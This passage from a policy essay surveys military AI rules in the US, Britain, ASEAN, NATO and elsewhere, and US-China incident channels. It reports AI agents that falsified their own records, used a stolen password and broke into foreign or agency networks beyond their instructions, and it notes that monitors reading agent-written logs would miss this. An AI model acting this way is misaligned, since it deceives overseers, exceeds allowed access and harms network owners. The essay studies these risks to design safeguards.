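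A deceptive agent is a harder case. If the agent were part of a weapon, the directive's tests for unexpected behaviour might reveal the deception, provided the agent behaved in the test as it would in use. An agent that manages supplies or attacks networks would not face those tests. NSPM-11 would require its users to monitor it, which might catch crude misconduct. But some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records, and a monitor who read only those records would miss what the agents had done. The memorandum doesn't require the records to come from a source the agent cannot alter.

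The published memorandum also gives little guidance on what to do once someone notices a problem. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, and it does not require anyone to report an incident. The definition covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so it might not cover an agent that did its job well by using a stolen password.

None of these rules would stop the United States from blaming the wrong country for an attack. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. If a president ordered a strike on State A because of forged evidence, and the missiles hit the base he had chosen, the engagement would be intended under that definition, and every weapon would have worked as the directive requires.

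If one of the Pentagon's own agents were suspected of an attack, complete monitoring logs could let officials establish within hours whether it had entered another country's network. But neither the directive nor the published part of NSPM-11 requires them to tell that country what they found.

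## What have other defence ministries and alliances proposed?

Britain's main directive on military AI covers both weapons and software that advises commanders, which the American rules leave as one of their gaps. Most other governments have published less. In Malaysia, whose defence review prompted Adam Leong's essay, the defence minister has announced new organisations and broad aims for military AI.

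### Malaysia and its neighbours

In September 2025, Malaysia launched a midterm review of the white paper that guides its armed forces until 2030. The white paper led to the creation of a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, known by its Malay initials, PSEP. According to Malay Mail (2026), Defence Minister Mohamed Khaled said in April that the command would work with the country's defence intelligence organisation to produce intelligence from live data. He wants all parts of the armed forces to operate as a single force by 2030. He also said that "true national defence combines advanced technology with human judgement".

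Speaking at the National Defence University, where Leong teaches, the minister, Mohamed Khaled, warned that information manipulation and "the weaponisation of AI" could destabilise a society without warning. *MINDEF Establishes PSEP Cyber Command To Boost Digital Defence Readiness* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that the ministry has offered the university a specialist role in AI and cybersecurity.

These threats come from people who use AI against Malaysia. Neither account of the speech mentions AI that acts outside its operators' instructions, or explains who must exercise human judgement and over what. The new command will need those responsibilities defined, because an integrated network would carry a chatbot's false claim to every unit as quickly as a true one. Leong wants the armed forces to study how AI itself might endanger the country, and the university could start with that problem.

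Defence ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a joint statement on military AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. The statement lists an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks (ASEAN, 2025). The ministers recognised a need for safeguards, including "human judgement and control over the use of force", and agreed that accountability "can never be transferred to machines".

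The accountability rule settles who answers for a mistake but doesn't prevent one, and an officer can be fully accountable without having effective control. "Overdependence" does describe the trust officials placed in the false report about the Chinese ship. The statement mentions misuse of AI only in general terms and doesn't mention disinformation, false accusations after an attack, or AI that escapes control.

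In a February statement, ASEAN's defence ministers committed to promote, develop and encourage various kinds of cooperation, with no deadlines or inspections. In October, The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025) reported that they were due to adopt a statement with nearly the same title, which may be the same text.

ASEAN's members have a reason to begin with cooperation. In a document published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, defence institutes from the region name members' unequal AI capabilities as a key challenge. A binding duty to test AI would achieve little in a country with nobody qualified to run the tests. But the ministers could have agreed to report serious failures to each other, which requires much less expertise.

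### Singapore's warning about agents

In *Opening Remarks by Permanent Secretary (Defence), Mr Joseph Leong* (2026), one of the top civil servants in Singapore's defence ministry came closer to addressing the fear of losing control. He said on 20 July that technology was moving from "just a tool, to an actor in its own right". By coincidence, OpenAI's staff connected the Hugging Face attack to their own agents on the same day.

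Joseph Leong said that AI agents now evaluate, decide and act at machine speed. They already hunt for malware and read millions of log entries without a person directing each step. He argued that one attacker with a capable model can do in minutes what once took a team months, so defenders who don't use the same technology will be badly exposed. But agents with access to secret data and weapons make it harder to say what human accountability means. "In the military domain, if we lose control, we risk chaos," he said, warning senior officers not to leave the problem to their IT departments.

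This claim is more modest than Adam Leong's. An agent can be an "actor" in this sense while doing exactly what its operators want. The Singaporean speech does not suggest that AI might seek power or start a war for its own ends.

Most of the measures that Joseph Leong announced concern how states behave in cyberspace. Singapore will chair the ASEAN defence ministers' meeting in 2027, and it wants their ministries to carry out 11 voluntary United Nations norms together, with written guidelines. It will also host the first ASEAN regional cyber exercise and strengthen a regional information centre. Under one of the UN norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker. Officials could practise this in an exercise, particularly if the organisers made a runaway AI agent one of the possible culprits. None of the measures would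 test or restrict the armed forces' own AI agents.

Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, has been more specific about targeting. He wants a "man in the loop" when AI helps to find targets and select weapons, according to *AI will change warfare but people remain core to SAF*, a CNA commentary by defence consultant Nicholas Fang. Chan said that leaving decisions to an algorithm the user doesn't understand would amount to a "dereliction of duty". His standard is better than a promise of human approval alone because it requires users to understand the algorithm. It would be even more useful if the ministry published a way to check whether an operator understands enough.

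### Who signs off on what in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns five principles from 2022 (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) into instructions for the ministry's staff. The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Because it is internal policy and not an act of Parliament, the ministry can rewrite it.

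Each use of AI gets a risk rating based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The Army, the Navy and the ministry's other main organisations handle moderate and minor risks themselves.

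The American directive requires senior review for certain types of weapon, whereas the British system also refers dangerous planning tools and software agents to senior officials. This wider coverage is an advantage because none of the agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 was part of a weapon.

The rating has a weakness because it measures the risk that remains after safeguards and assumes they work as intended. Suppose the Army wants an agent that orders spare parts and can log in to allies' databases. The project team first rates the risk as severe, then limits the agent's permissions, adds a log and lowers the rating to moderate. The Army can now approve the agent itself. That is reasonable if the limits hold, but they may not. OpenAI wrongly believed it had cut its agents off from the internet. Someone outside the team should try to break the safeguards before anyone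 accepts the lower rating. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but doesn't require it.

The directive addresses false intelligence, warning that "credibly incorrect outputs" from language models may mislead people into poor decisions. Staff must clearly label any document or image they produce with AI. If the software advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and where they came from. When AI supports an important or risky decision, a subject-matter expert should do additional checks.

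If the report on the Chinese ship had carried the mandatory label, officials would have known about the chatbot before they prepared to board. The ministry only recommends the expert check, which could have exposed the false claim about the cargo. For intelligence reports, it should give the check priority over the label.

An analyst might also think the directive didn't apply. It excludes common office tools (its example is Microsoft's Copilot) if the material they produce carries little risk. An intelligence report that could send commandos onto a ship clearly carries more risk, but the analyst may not know in advance how others will use the answer.

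### Testing after a system enters service

British testing rules rely on a defined set of conditions in which an AI system is supposed to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. Suppose a drone learns to recognise armoured vehicles from summer footage of an English training area, and the Army wants to use it in Estonia in January. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, its life would go roughly as follows:

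1. The developers define the conditions, such as weather, terrain and types of vehicle, and keep the data for training, testing and final verification separate.
2. They test the drone throughout those conditions and at the edges, for example in light snow. They must also show that it behaves safely outside them.
3. Before the move to Estonia, the team analyses how the new environment differs from the one in which it tested the drone.
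4. After each update, it tests the old abilities as well as the new ones, because a model that learns to recognise snow-covered tanks may get worse at recognising tractors.
5. In service, staff monitor both the drone's performance and its surroundings, in case either moves outside the approved limits.

The strongest British rule against loss of control is that if a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Under this rule, OpenAI's responders would have had to withdraw the system for review in early July, when they instead patched the software and let the tests resume.

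The rule works only if somebody notices the behaviour. JSP 936, like the American memorandum NSPM-11, requires monitoring but does not require records that the AI cannot alter. JSP 936 also suggests that future systems may need to defend and monitor themselves "with minimal manual interference". This makes sense against an attack that spreads in seconds, but such a system would be an agent with wide access and few people watching it.

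The directive requires developers to analyse the risk of data poisoning and record where training data came from, which helps against an enemy who plants false material for the software to find. It does not cover disinformation aimed at the public or at commanders through other channels. It also gives no guidance on what to do if another government might mistake a British agent's intrusion for an attack.

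### Would Britain let a machine choose targets?

In late May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take people out of targeting decisions when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. According to the Greek news site in.gr, he was referring to exceptional cases and said that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were having the same debate.

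Carns said his position did not contradict official policy, and he may have been right, because the policy does not plainly contain the requirement that Semafor describes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this phrase could allow a commander to choose only the area, time and type of target.

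JSP 936 contains no list of forbidden systems, because the ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It requires "meaningful human control", and for each intended use somebody must explain where people are involved and who is accountable. The ministry could therefore let a weapon choose targets without changing its policy, by changing that explanation. It promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. A useful revision would specify what a commander must know and decide before launching such a weapon.

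Carns's argument about adversaries is weaker outside missile defence and jammed drones, because an army that spends ten minutes checking a target before a planned strike may lose very little.

Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that 26 companies won places in January on a four-year contract to supply software for Asgard, a British programme to help the Army find and strike targets faster. The contract is for the "decide" stage, between finding a target and attacking it. Critics told the outlet that faster decisions would inevitably kill more civilians, but this is not inevitable if the Army spends some of the time saved on checking. JSP 936 covers decision-support tools, so Asgard will be a good test of the directive.

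### NATO, France, Japan and Australia

In October 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and the reduction of bias. Governability, the most relevant to loss of control, means that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO warned that AI-enabled disinformation could affect elections and demoralise armed forces.

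The principles are political commitments, and each country applies them through its own rules. Britain calls its principles "closely aligned" with NATO's. NATO set up a board to develop a certification standard, which would let one member rely on another's tests. In February 2023 NATO said it hoped to finish the standard by the end of that year, but in November 2024 the British directive still described it as under development. In 2025, before the standard was widely in use, the alliance bought its own version of the Maven targeting software.

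France is one of three other countries that have added safeguards. Its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in April 2021 but accepted weapons with limited autonomy, subject to conditions. The committee defined fully autonomous weapons partly by their ability to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework. This definition addresses the fear that a machine will act outside its instructions, but it is less helpful for a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, whose operators fixed the rules before launch.

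Japan tries to stop unacceptable weapons earlier than the Pentagon, whose weapons directive does not cover early research. Under guidelines from June 2025, Japan's defence ministry sorts research projects by how much AI affects the equipment's destructive power. The riskier ones undergo legal, policy and technical reviews, and the ministry will not develop a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Stopping an unacceptable project early costs less, but officials must judge the weapon before they know how it will behave.

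*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Australia's defence science agency published in 2021, asks developers how they will record an AI system's actions. Good records could help a government prove whether its AI agent entered a foreign network. But the method is a technical report, not official policy, and doesn't oblige anyone to share the records.

| Source of the policy | Document | Force | Decision support | Disinformation | Misattributed attacks |
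|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Minister's speech, 2026 | Statement of aims | No specific rule | Names the threat | No |
| ASEAN | Joint statement, 2025 | Political commitment | In general terms | No | Only "miscalculation" |
| Singapore | Official's speech, 2026 | Announced plans | In general terms | Names the threat | Through UN cyber norms |
| United Kingdom | JSP 936, 2024 | Binding on staff | Yes, in detail | Poisoned data only | No |
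| NATO | Principles, 2021, and revised strategy, 2024 | Political commitment | Yes | Names the threat | No |
| France | Ethics committee opinion, 2021 | Advisory | No, weapons only | No | No |
| Japan | Research guidelines, 2025 | Internal guidelines | Not clearly | No | No |
| Australia | Technical report, 2021 | Advisory | Yes | No | Only through records |

The last column is nearly empty because most of these documents, like the American rules, cover how a ministry should build and use its own AI, not how it should judge who carried out an attack.

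### Does anyone check?

Britain's Ministry of Defence relies on named officials to check that staff follow its AI principles. Each main organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that an auditor could examine. According to UK Defence Journal, the ministry's progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), says that each major organisation has made its appointment.

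This shows that the ministry has filled the posts, but not that the officers have stopped or changed a project. More informative figures would include how many systems each organisation rated severe, how many it withdrew, and how many went ahead without meeting every requirement. JSP 936 allows exceptions if the team assesses and manages the extra risk, and its cover note calls the directive an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

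Money may also be a problem. "Responsible AI is not free," according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), which mention the cost of training and technical assurance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines practical challenges in applying the directive, but it reviews the directive's requirements and does not audit projects.

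The most recent evidence is *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which reports, from a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because the directive requires a label on each product, not a central register, and makes users of exempt office tools responsible for checking the output. The foreword to JSP 936 itself discloses that AI helped to write it. But without a central record, the ministry can't easily tell how often staff omit the label, or find every document that relied on a tool later found to be faulty.

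Parliament has looked at the policy, but not at compliance with JSP 936. A House of Lords committee published its report on AI in weapon systems, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023, almost a year before JSP 936 was issued. Its chairman, Lord Lisvane, said the government's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" had not lived up to reality. The government replied that it was already cautious. No public audit has surveyed British projects as the GAO surveyed ten American ones.

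Secrecy makes such an audit harder, as Action on Armed Violence, a British campaign group, complains in *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026). Ministries have a good reason to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, because an enemy could use a published list of the conditions in which a drone fails. That reason is less convincing for the method of rating risk. JSP 936 left that method to an unpublished second part, so outsiders can't tell what makes a targeting tool "severe" instead of "moderate". MPs or auditors with security clearance could examine individual ratings without publishing them.

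Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. These records matter for testing as well as for justice, because the engineers who monitor the targeting software may count a mistaken strike as a success if nobody establishes whom it killed.

### Relying on someone else's software

Few countries can build the most capable AI models themselves. JSP 936 requires AI from a supplier to meet the same standard as AI the ministry makes, and the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI complies with British policy. The origin of all training data must be "assured and documented". A supplier could probably do this for a model trained on 50,000 pictures of tanks, but would struggle to do it for a large language model trained on much of the public internet, where an attacker may have planted a few hundred documents. The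 ministry will have to either do without such models in serious work or make exceptions and test the finished models more thoroughly.

A foreign government or company might also withdraw the software. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch", even as the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI and autonomy partnership with Washington in September. The article recommends mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Testing would help find hidden faults, but it can't guarantee that a supplier will keep a service running during a war.

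Malaysia wants to develop its own technology and rely less on foreign suppliers. Singapore will instead invest in evaluating other people's models and in software that lets its cyber defenders choose between them, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models*. This is a civilian strategy, but it would suit a small defence ministry, which can train a team of testers much sooner than it can build a competitive model. The ministry would also need to practise switching models, because a replacement may fail in different ways from the one its officers know.

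NATO members face the same choice with satellites and data. Ukraine depends on Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?* reports that a participant at a NATO conference in November 2026 said a country needs to be only "sovereign enough". For AI, a reasonable minimum would be that a country can inspect a system's logs, switch it off without asking the supplier, and keep fighting if the supplier switches it off.

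## How can states stop a machine's act from being mistaken for an attack?

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Two days later, after Pakistan's army had described the incident publicly, India admitted that it had fired the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately and demanded a joint investigation. India investigated alone and in August dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

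A government whose AI agent damages another country's network would have the same two problems. It would have to come forward before the victim settles on an explanation, and offer evidence beyond its own word. Pakistan had radar tracks and wreckage, but the victim of an intrusion may have only an IP address in a data centre and some familiar hacking tools, which could point to several culprits.

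### Signals at sea and the hotline

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks on its ships, and to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. Each side normally had to give three to five days' warning of activities that endangered ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them.

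The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it required little trust because a captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance. Governments could write a similar list of forbidden acts for AI agents, such as entering nuclear command networks or hospital systems, and hold similar yearly meetings of people who know the equipment.

Other parts of the naval approach are harder to apply to AI agents. A warship flies a flag and has a captain who can answer a signal, while an AI agent may work through rented computers in several countries. Cyber units also work in secret, whereas navies sail openly. Suppose a spy agency sends an AI agent to copy files from a foreign ministry and the agent deletes them instead. The agency can't report the accident without admitting to the spying, so it will probably keep quiet. A duty to report has a better chance of working if it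 covers only targets that both governments have promised to leave alone.

In an agreement signed in September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each had to reduce the chance that its actions would be misread, and either could ask the other for information. A government did not need to know what had gone wrong before it sent a message. An AI agreement should include the same feature, since finding the cause of an agent's behaviour can take weeks.

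Messages of this kind have worked. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Moscow over the hotline, a teleprinter link set up in 1963, that they were going only to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships in the eastern Mediterranean, so Moscow had some way to check where the planes went. A message saying "our agent is not attacking you" is harder to check, unless it includes the agent's addresses and login details so that the victim can find it and block it.

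A warning must also reach the people watching for an attack. Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket on 25 January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. In a milder case of the same failure, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unseen in an agency inbox.

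In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks an AI channel could be modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, if it avoids their limitations. The centers' staff exchange notifications at all hours. Officers who send routine notices every week know that the line works and who will answer it. But such a centre can only pass on what its government knows and decides to send. In the United States, companies own most advanced agents, so the channel would also need a domestic rule requiring them to report to the government quickly.

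### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China announced an AI incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. American officials had proposed it when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The last row of the table covers what each side reported after the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

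| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after 19 November | No autonomous "major military actions" | AI must always remain under human control |

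The difference in names could matter. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders chose it for the "emerging technologies" that the arrangement covers. An official could read that as excluding older, simpler software, which can also break into a power station's computers.

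Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what the other side should do after an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor interviewed by AFP asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. These incidents would need different people using the channel, because a central banker, for example, can't tell a cyber command how to block an agent.

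In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls the hotline "a step in the right direction". He worries about AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in either country, because it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A hotline lets the two governments discuss such an incident, but it doesn't settle how either could give that assurance.

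After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. China's government was angry and reluctant to be seen talking to Washington. An incident channel therefore needs duty officers who can take a technical message without first asking their leaders whether relations are good enough.

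It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. China's commerce ministry had already counted a September session within the two countries' trade consultations as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the next one. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and they may regard that conversation as the exchange. Accounts of the summit describe no separate meeting of officials, and none reports that the channel is working.

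Trump returned with a promise of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when negotiations would start. Bessent was more specific on television on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying the two governments agree that neither should start a major military operation without a person involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to coordinate against its risks.

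Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether Bessent's version would require a commander to confirm every strike or let them approve a whole operation once. If one approval is enough, even the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia might comply, because people decided to launch it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

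War on the Rocks is probably right to judge the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and by that standard the agreement is a reasonable start. The 1963 hotline did not reduce arsenals either, but the agreement that set it up specified the equipment and the cable route, and the two governments were using the hotline within months.

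### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

A misread intrusion would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear forces. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first such joint statement by their two countries. It was not a treaty, and no official talks on the subject followed, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of a New York Times report.

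The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 also makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it attaches no penalty. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

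In a joint 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This commitment is broader than Biden and Xi's sentence, which covers only the decision. It also covers the warning and advice that inform the decision, and the launch that follows.

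Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither commitment. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which is thought to let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership is lost. As far as outsiders know, the crew still has to decide whether to give that order.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin had a chance to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the dialogue has no timetable and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

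Keeping a person at the launch console doesn't protect that person from bad information. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, some of whom fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles before China can retaliate. According to a summary of the report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, they think AI could cut the time for a decision in a nuclear crisis from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. That figure is a forecast, not a measurement, and it comes from researchers with a reason to worry about American strength. But a government that believes the forecast has an incentive to launch on warning, before it has checked whether the warning is real.

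In those conditions, Chinese officers who found a runaway agent in a missile unit's network might think the Americans were preparing a first strike, even if the agent had broken in only to store files. Washington and Beijing could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep all agents out of each other's nuclear command and warning systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists similar proposals, including a red line around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks. Neither side could fully verify the other's compliance, but the agreement would give a government whose agent intruded by accident an obvious reason to report it at once, since silence would look like a violation.

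Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have more potential than agreements elsewhere in either field. The claim is hopeful, given that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the non-proliferation review conference failed to agree on a final document. Still, governments sacrifice little by promising not to automate a launch, because leaders rarely want to give up that power.

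### What the wider talks cover

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, 79/239, in December 2024. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. That scope includes chatbots that mislead analysts and agents that generate false stories. A successor resolution in 2025, 80/58, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly also adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which the United States and Russia opposed.

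UN General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, and neither 79/239 nor 80/58 sets up a way to report an incident, but they give smaller countries a place to ask for one. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia, where the intruder came from a company in an allied country. Nor would it help a Southeast Asian country caught between the agents of two larger powers.

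Another set of talks, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has lost support among the largest powers. The United States and China endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023, and the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Better training might have helped with the false report about the Chinese ship, but the principles don't include a procedure for one government to explain its agent's behaviour to another.

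The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, has the narrowest scope. Its members had a text on autonomous weapons from their September talks, and their review conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16–20 November, was due to decide whether to start negotiating a binding agreement based on it. They take decisions by consensus, so one opponent can block a mandate to negotiate, and Actualno reports that both the United States and Russia oppose a global ban. Whatever the conference decided, rules on weapons that select and attack targets would not cover an intelligence chatbot or a software agent in somebody's network. They could still help if a drone crossed a border and hit the wrong country, because an agreed duty to limit where it can fly would give the victim a standard for judging the excuse.

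### "It was the AI"

The main objection to all of this is that a guilty government could blame a rogue AI, while an innocent one would not be believed. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 shows how both can happen in one case. China said it was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected this and called it a spy balloon. In September that year General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said that winds had probably pushed it over the country and that it had sent no intelligence back. So China may have told the truth about the accident but been disbelieved because it lied about the balloon's purpose.

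A bare statement from the suspect is weak evidence because guilty and innocent governments would both make it. Suppose investigators think an intrusion into their power grid was deliberate with a probability of 60%, and a runaway agent's accident with a probability of 40%. State A then says that its agent did it by mistake. If A would say this in 90% of real accidents, and in 60% of deliberate attacks that the victim had caught, the two explanations become equally likely:

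Accident: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

Deliberate attack: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

A's statement has raised the probability of an accident only from 40% to 50%, which would reassure few governments. A could raise it further by handing over records of the agent's work that match the victim's own logs, but how much further depends almost entirely on how hard the records are to fake. If A could produce matching records in 70% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the probability of an accident rises to about 93%. If A is good at forging records and could produce a match in 35% of deliberate attacks, it rises to only 67%.

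Governments can make faking harder without showing each other their secrets in advance:

1. Software outside the agent's reach copies every command the agent runs.
2. Each hour, a computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from that record, much as a signing camera does from a photograph.
3. The government sends only the code to a neutral body or to the other government.
4. After an incident, it hands over the record for the hours in question.
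5. The victim recalculates the code, checks that it matches, and compares the record with its own logs.

This proves that nobody rewrote the record after sending the code, but not that the record was complete or that no officer ordered the attack by telephone. A government planning a real attack could also use an agent it had never registered. The victim has to reveal some of its own logs to make the comparison, which shows a rival how it monitors its network. Militaries will resist that, so the arrangement may work first for companies' agents and civilian infrastructure.

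The timing of a disclosure is an easier test of intent. A spy who has entered a network unnoticed will rarely announce it, because the victim will then throw him out. When OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion that the government had not found, the disclosure was evidence that nobody wanted to exploit the access. It would have been weaker evidence if Australian officials had already traced the agent to OpenAI. This is the strongest argument for a duty to notify early, and it gives an innocent government a selfish reason to comply.

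States can also make it less useful to blame the software. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, a treaty already made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Moscow eventually paid C$3 million. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a state would pay for repairs after an accident as well as an attack, so blaming the software would not save it money. International law already does something similar for armed forces, holding a state responsible for what they do in their official capacity even when they exceed their orders. A government whose military deployed an AI agent would struggle to argue that software deserves a more lenient rule than soldiers.

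None of this stops a government that is determined to lie. But governments can already deny an attack by blaming patriotic hackers or a stolen tool, and one that blames its own AI at least admits where the attack came from. A doubtful excuse can even be useful. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Nikita Khrushchev suggested that President Eisenhower might not have known about the flight, which gave Eisenhower a way to save a planned summit. Eisenhower took responsibility and the summit collapsed. A victim that doesn't want a war may sensibly accept "it was the AI" once, provided that the state responsible for the agent shuts it down and pays for the damage. The victim would have much less reason to accept the same excuse after a second accident of the same kind.

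A joint investigation would be the best check but the hardest to arrange quickly, as Pakistan found in 2022. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on who could investigate, what they could read and how they could question the staff who ran the agent. They could rehearse this with an invented incident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. A modest first step would be a drill in which American and Chinese duty officers had to report a runaway agent, find it and shut it down. The drill would also test whether the hotline is answered at night.
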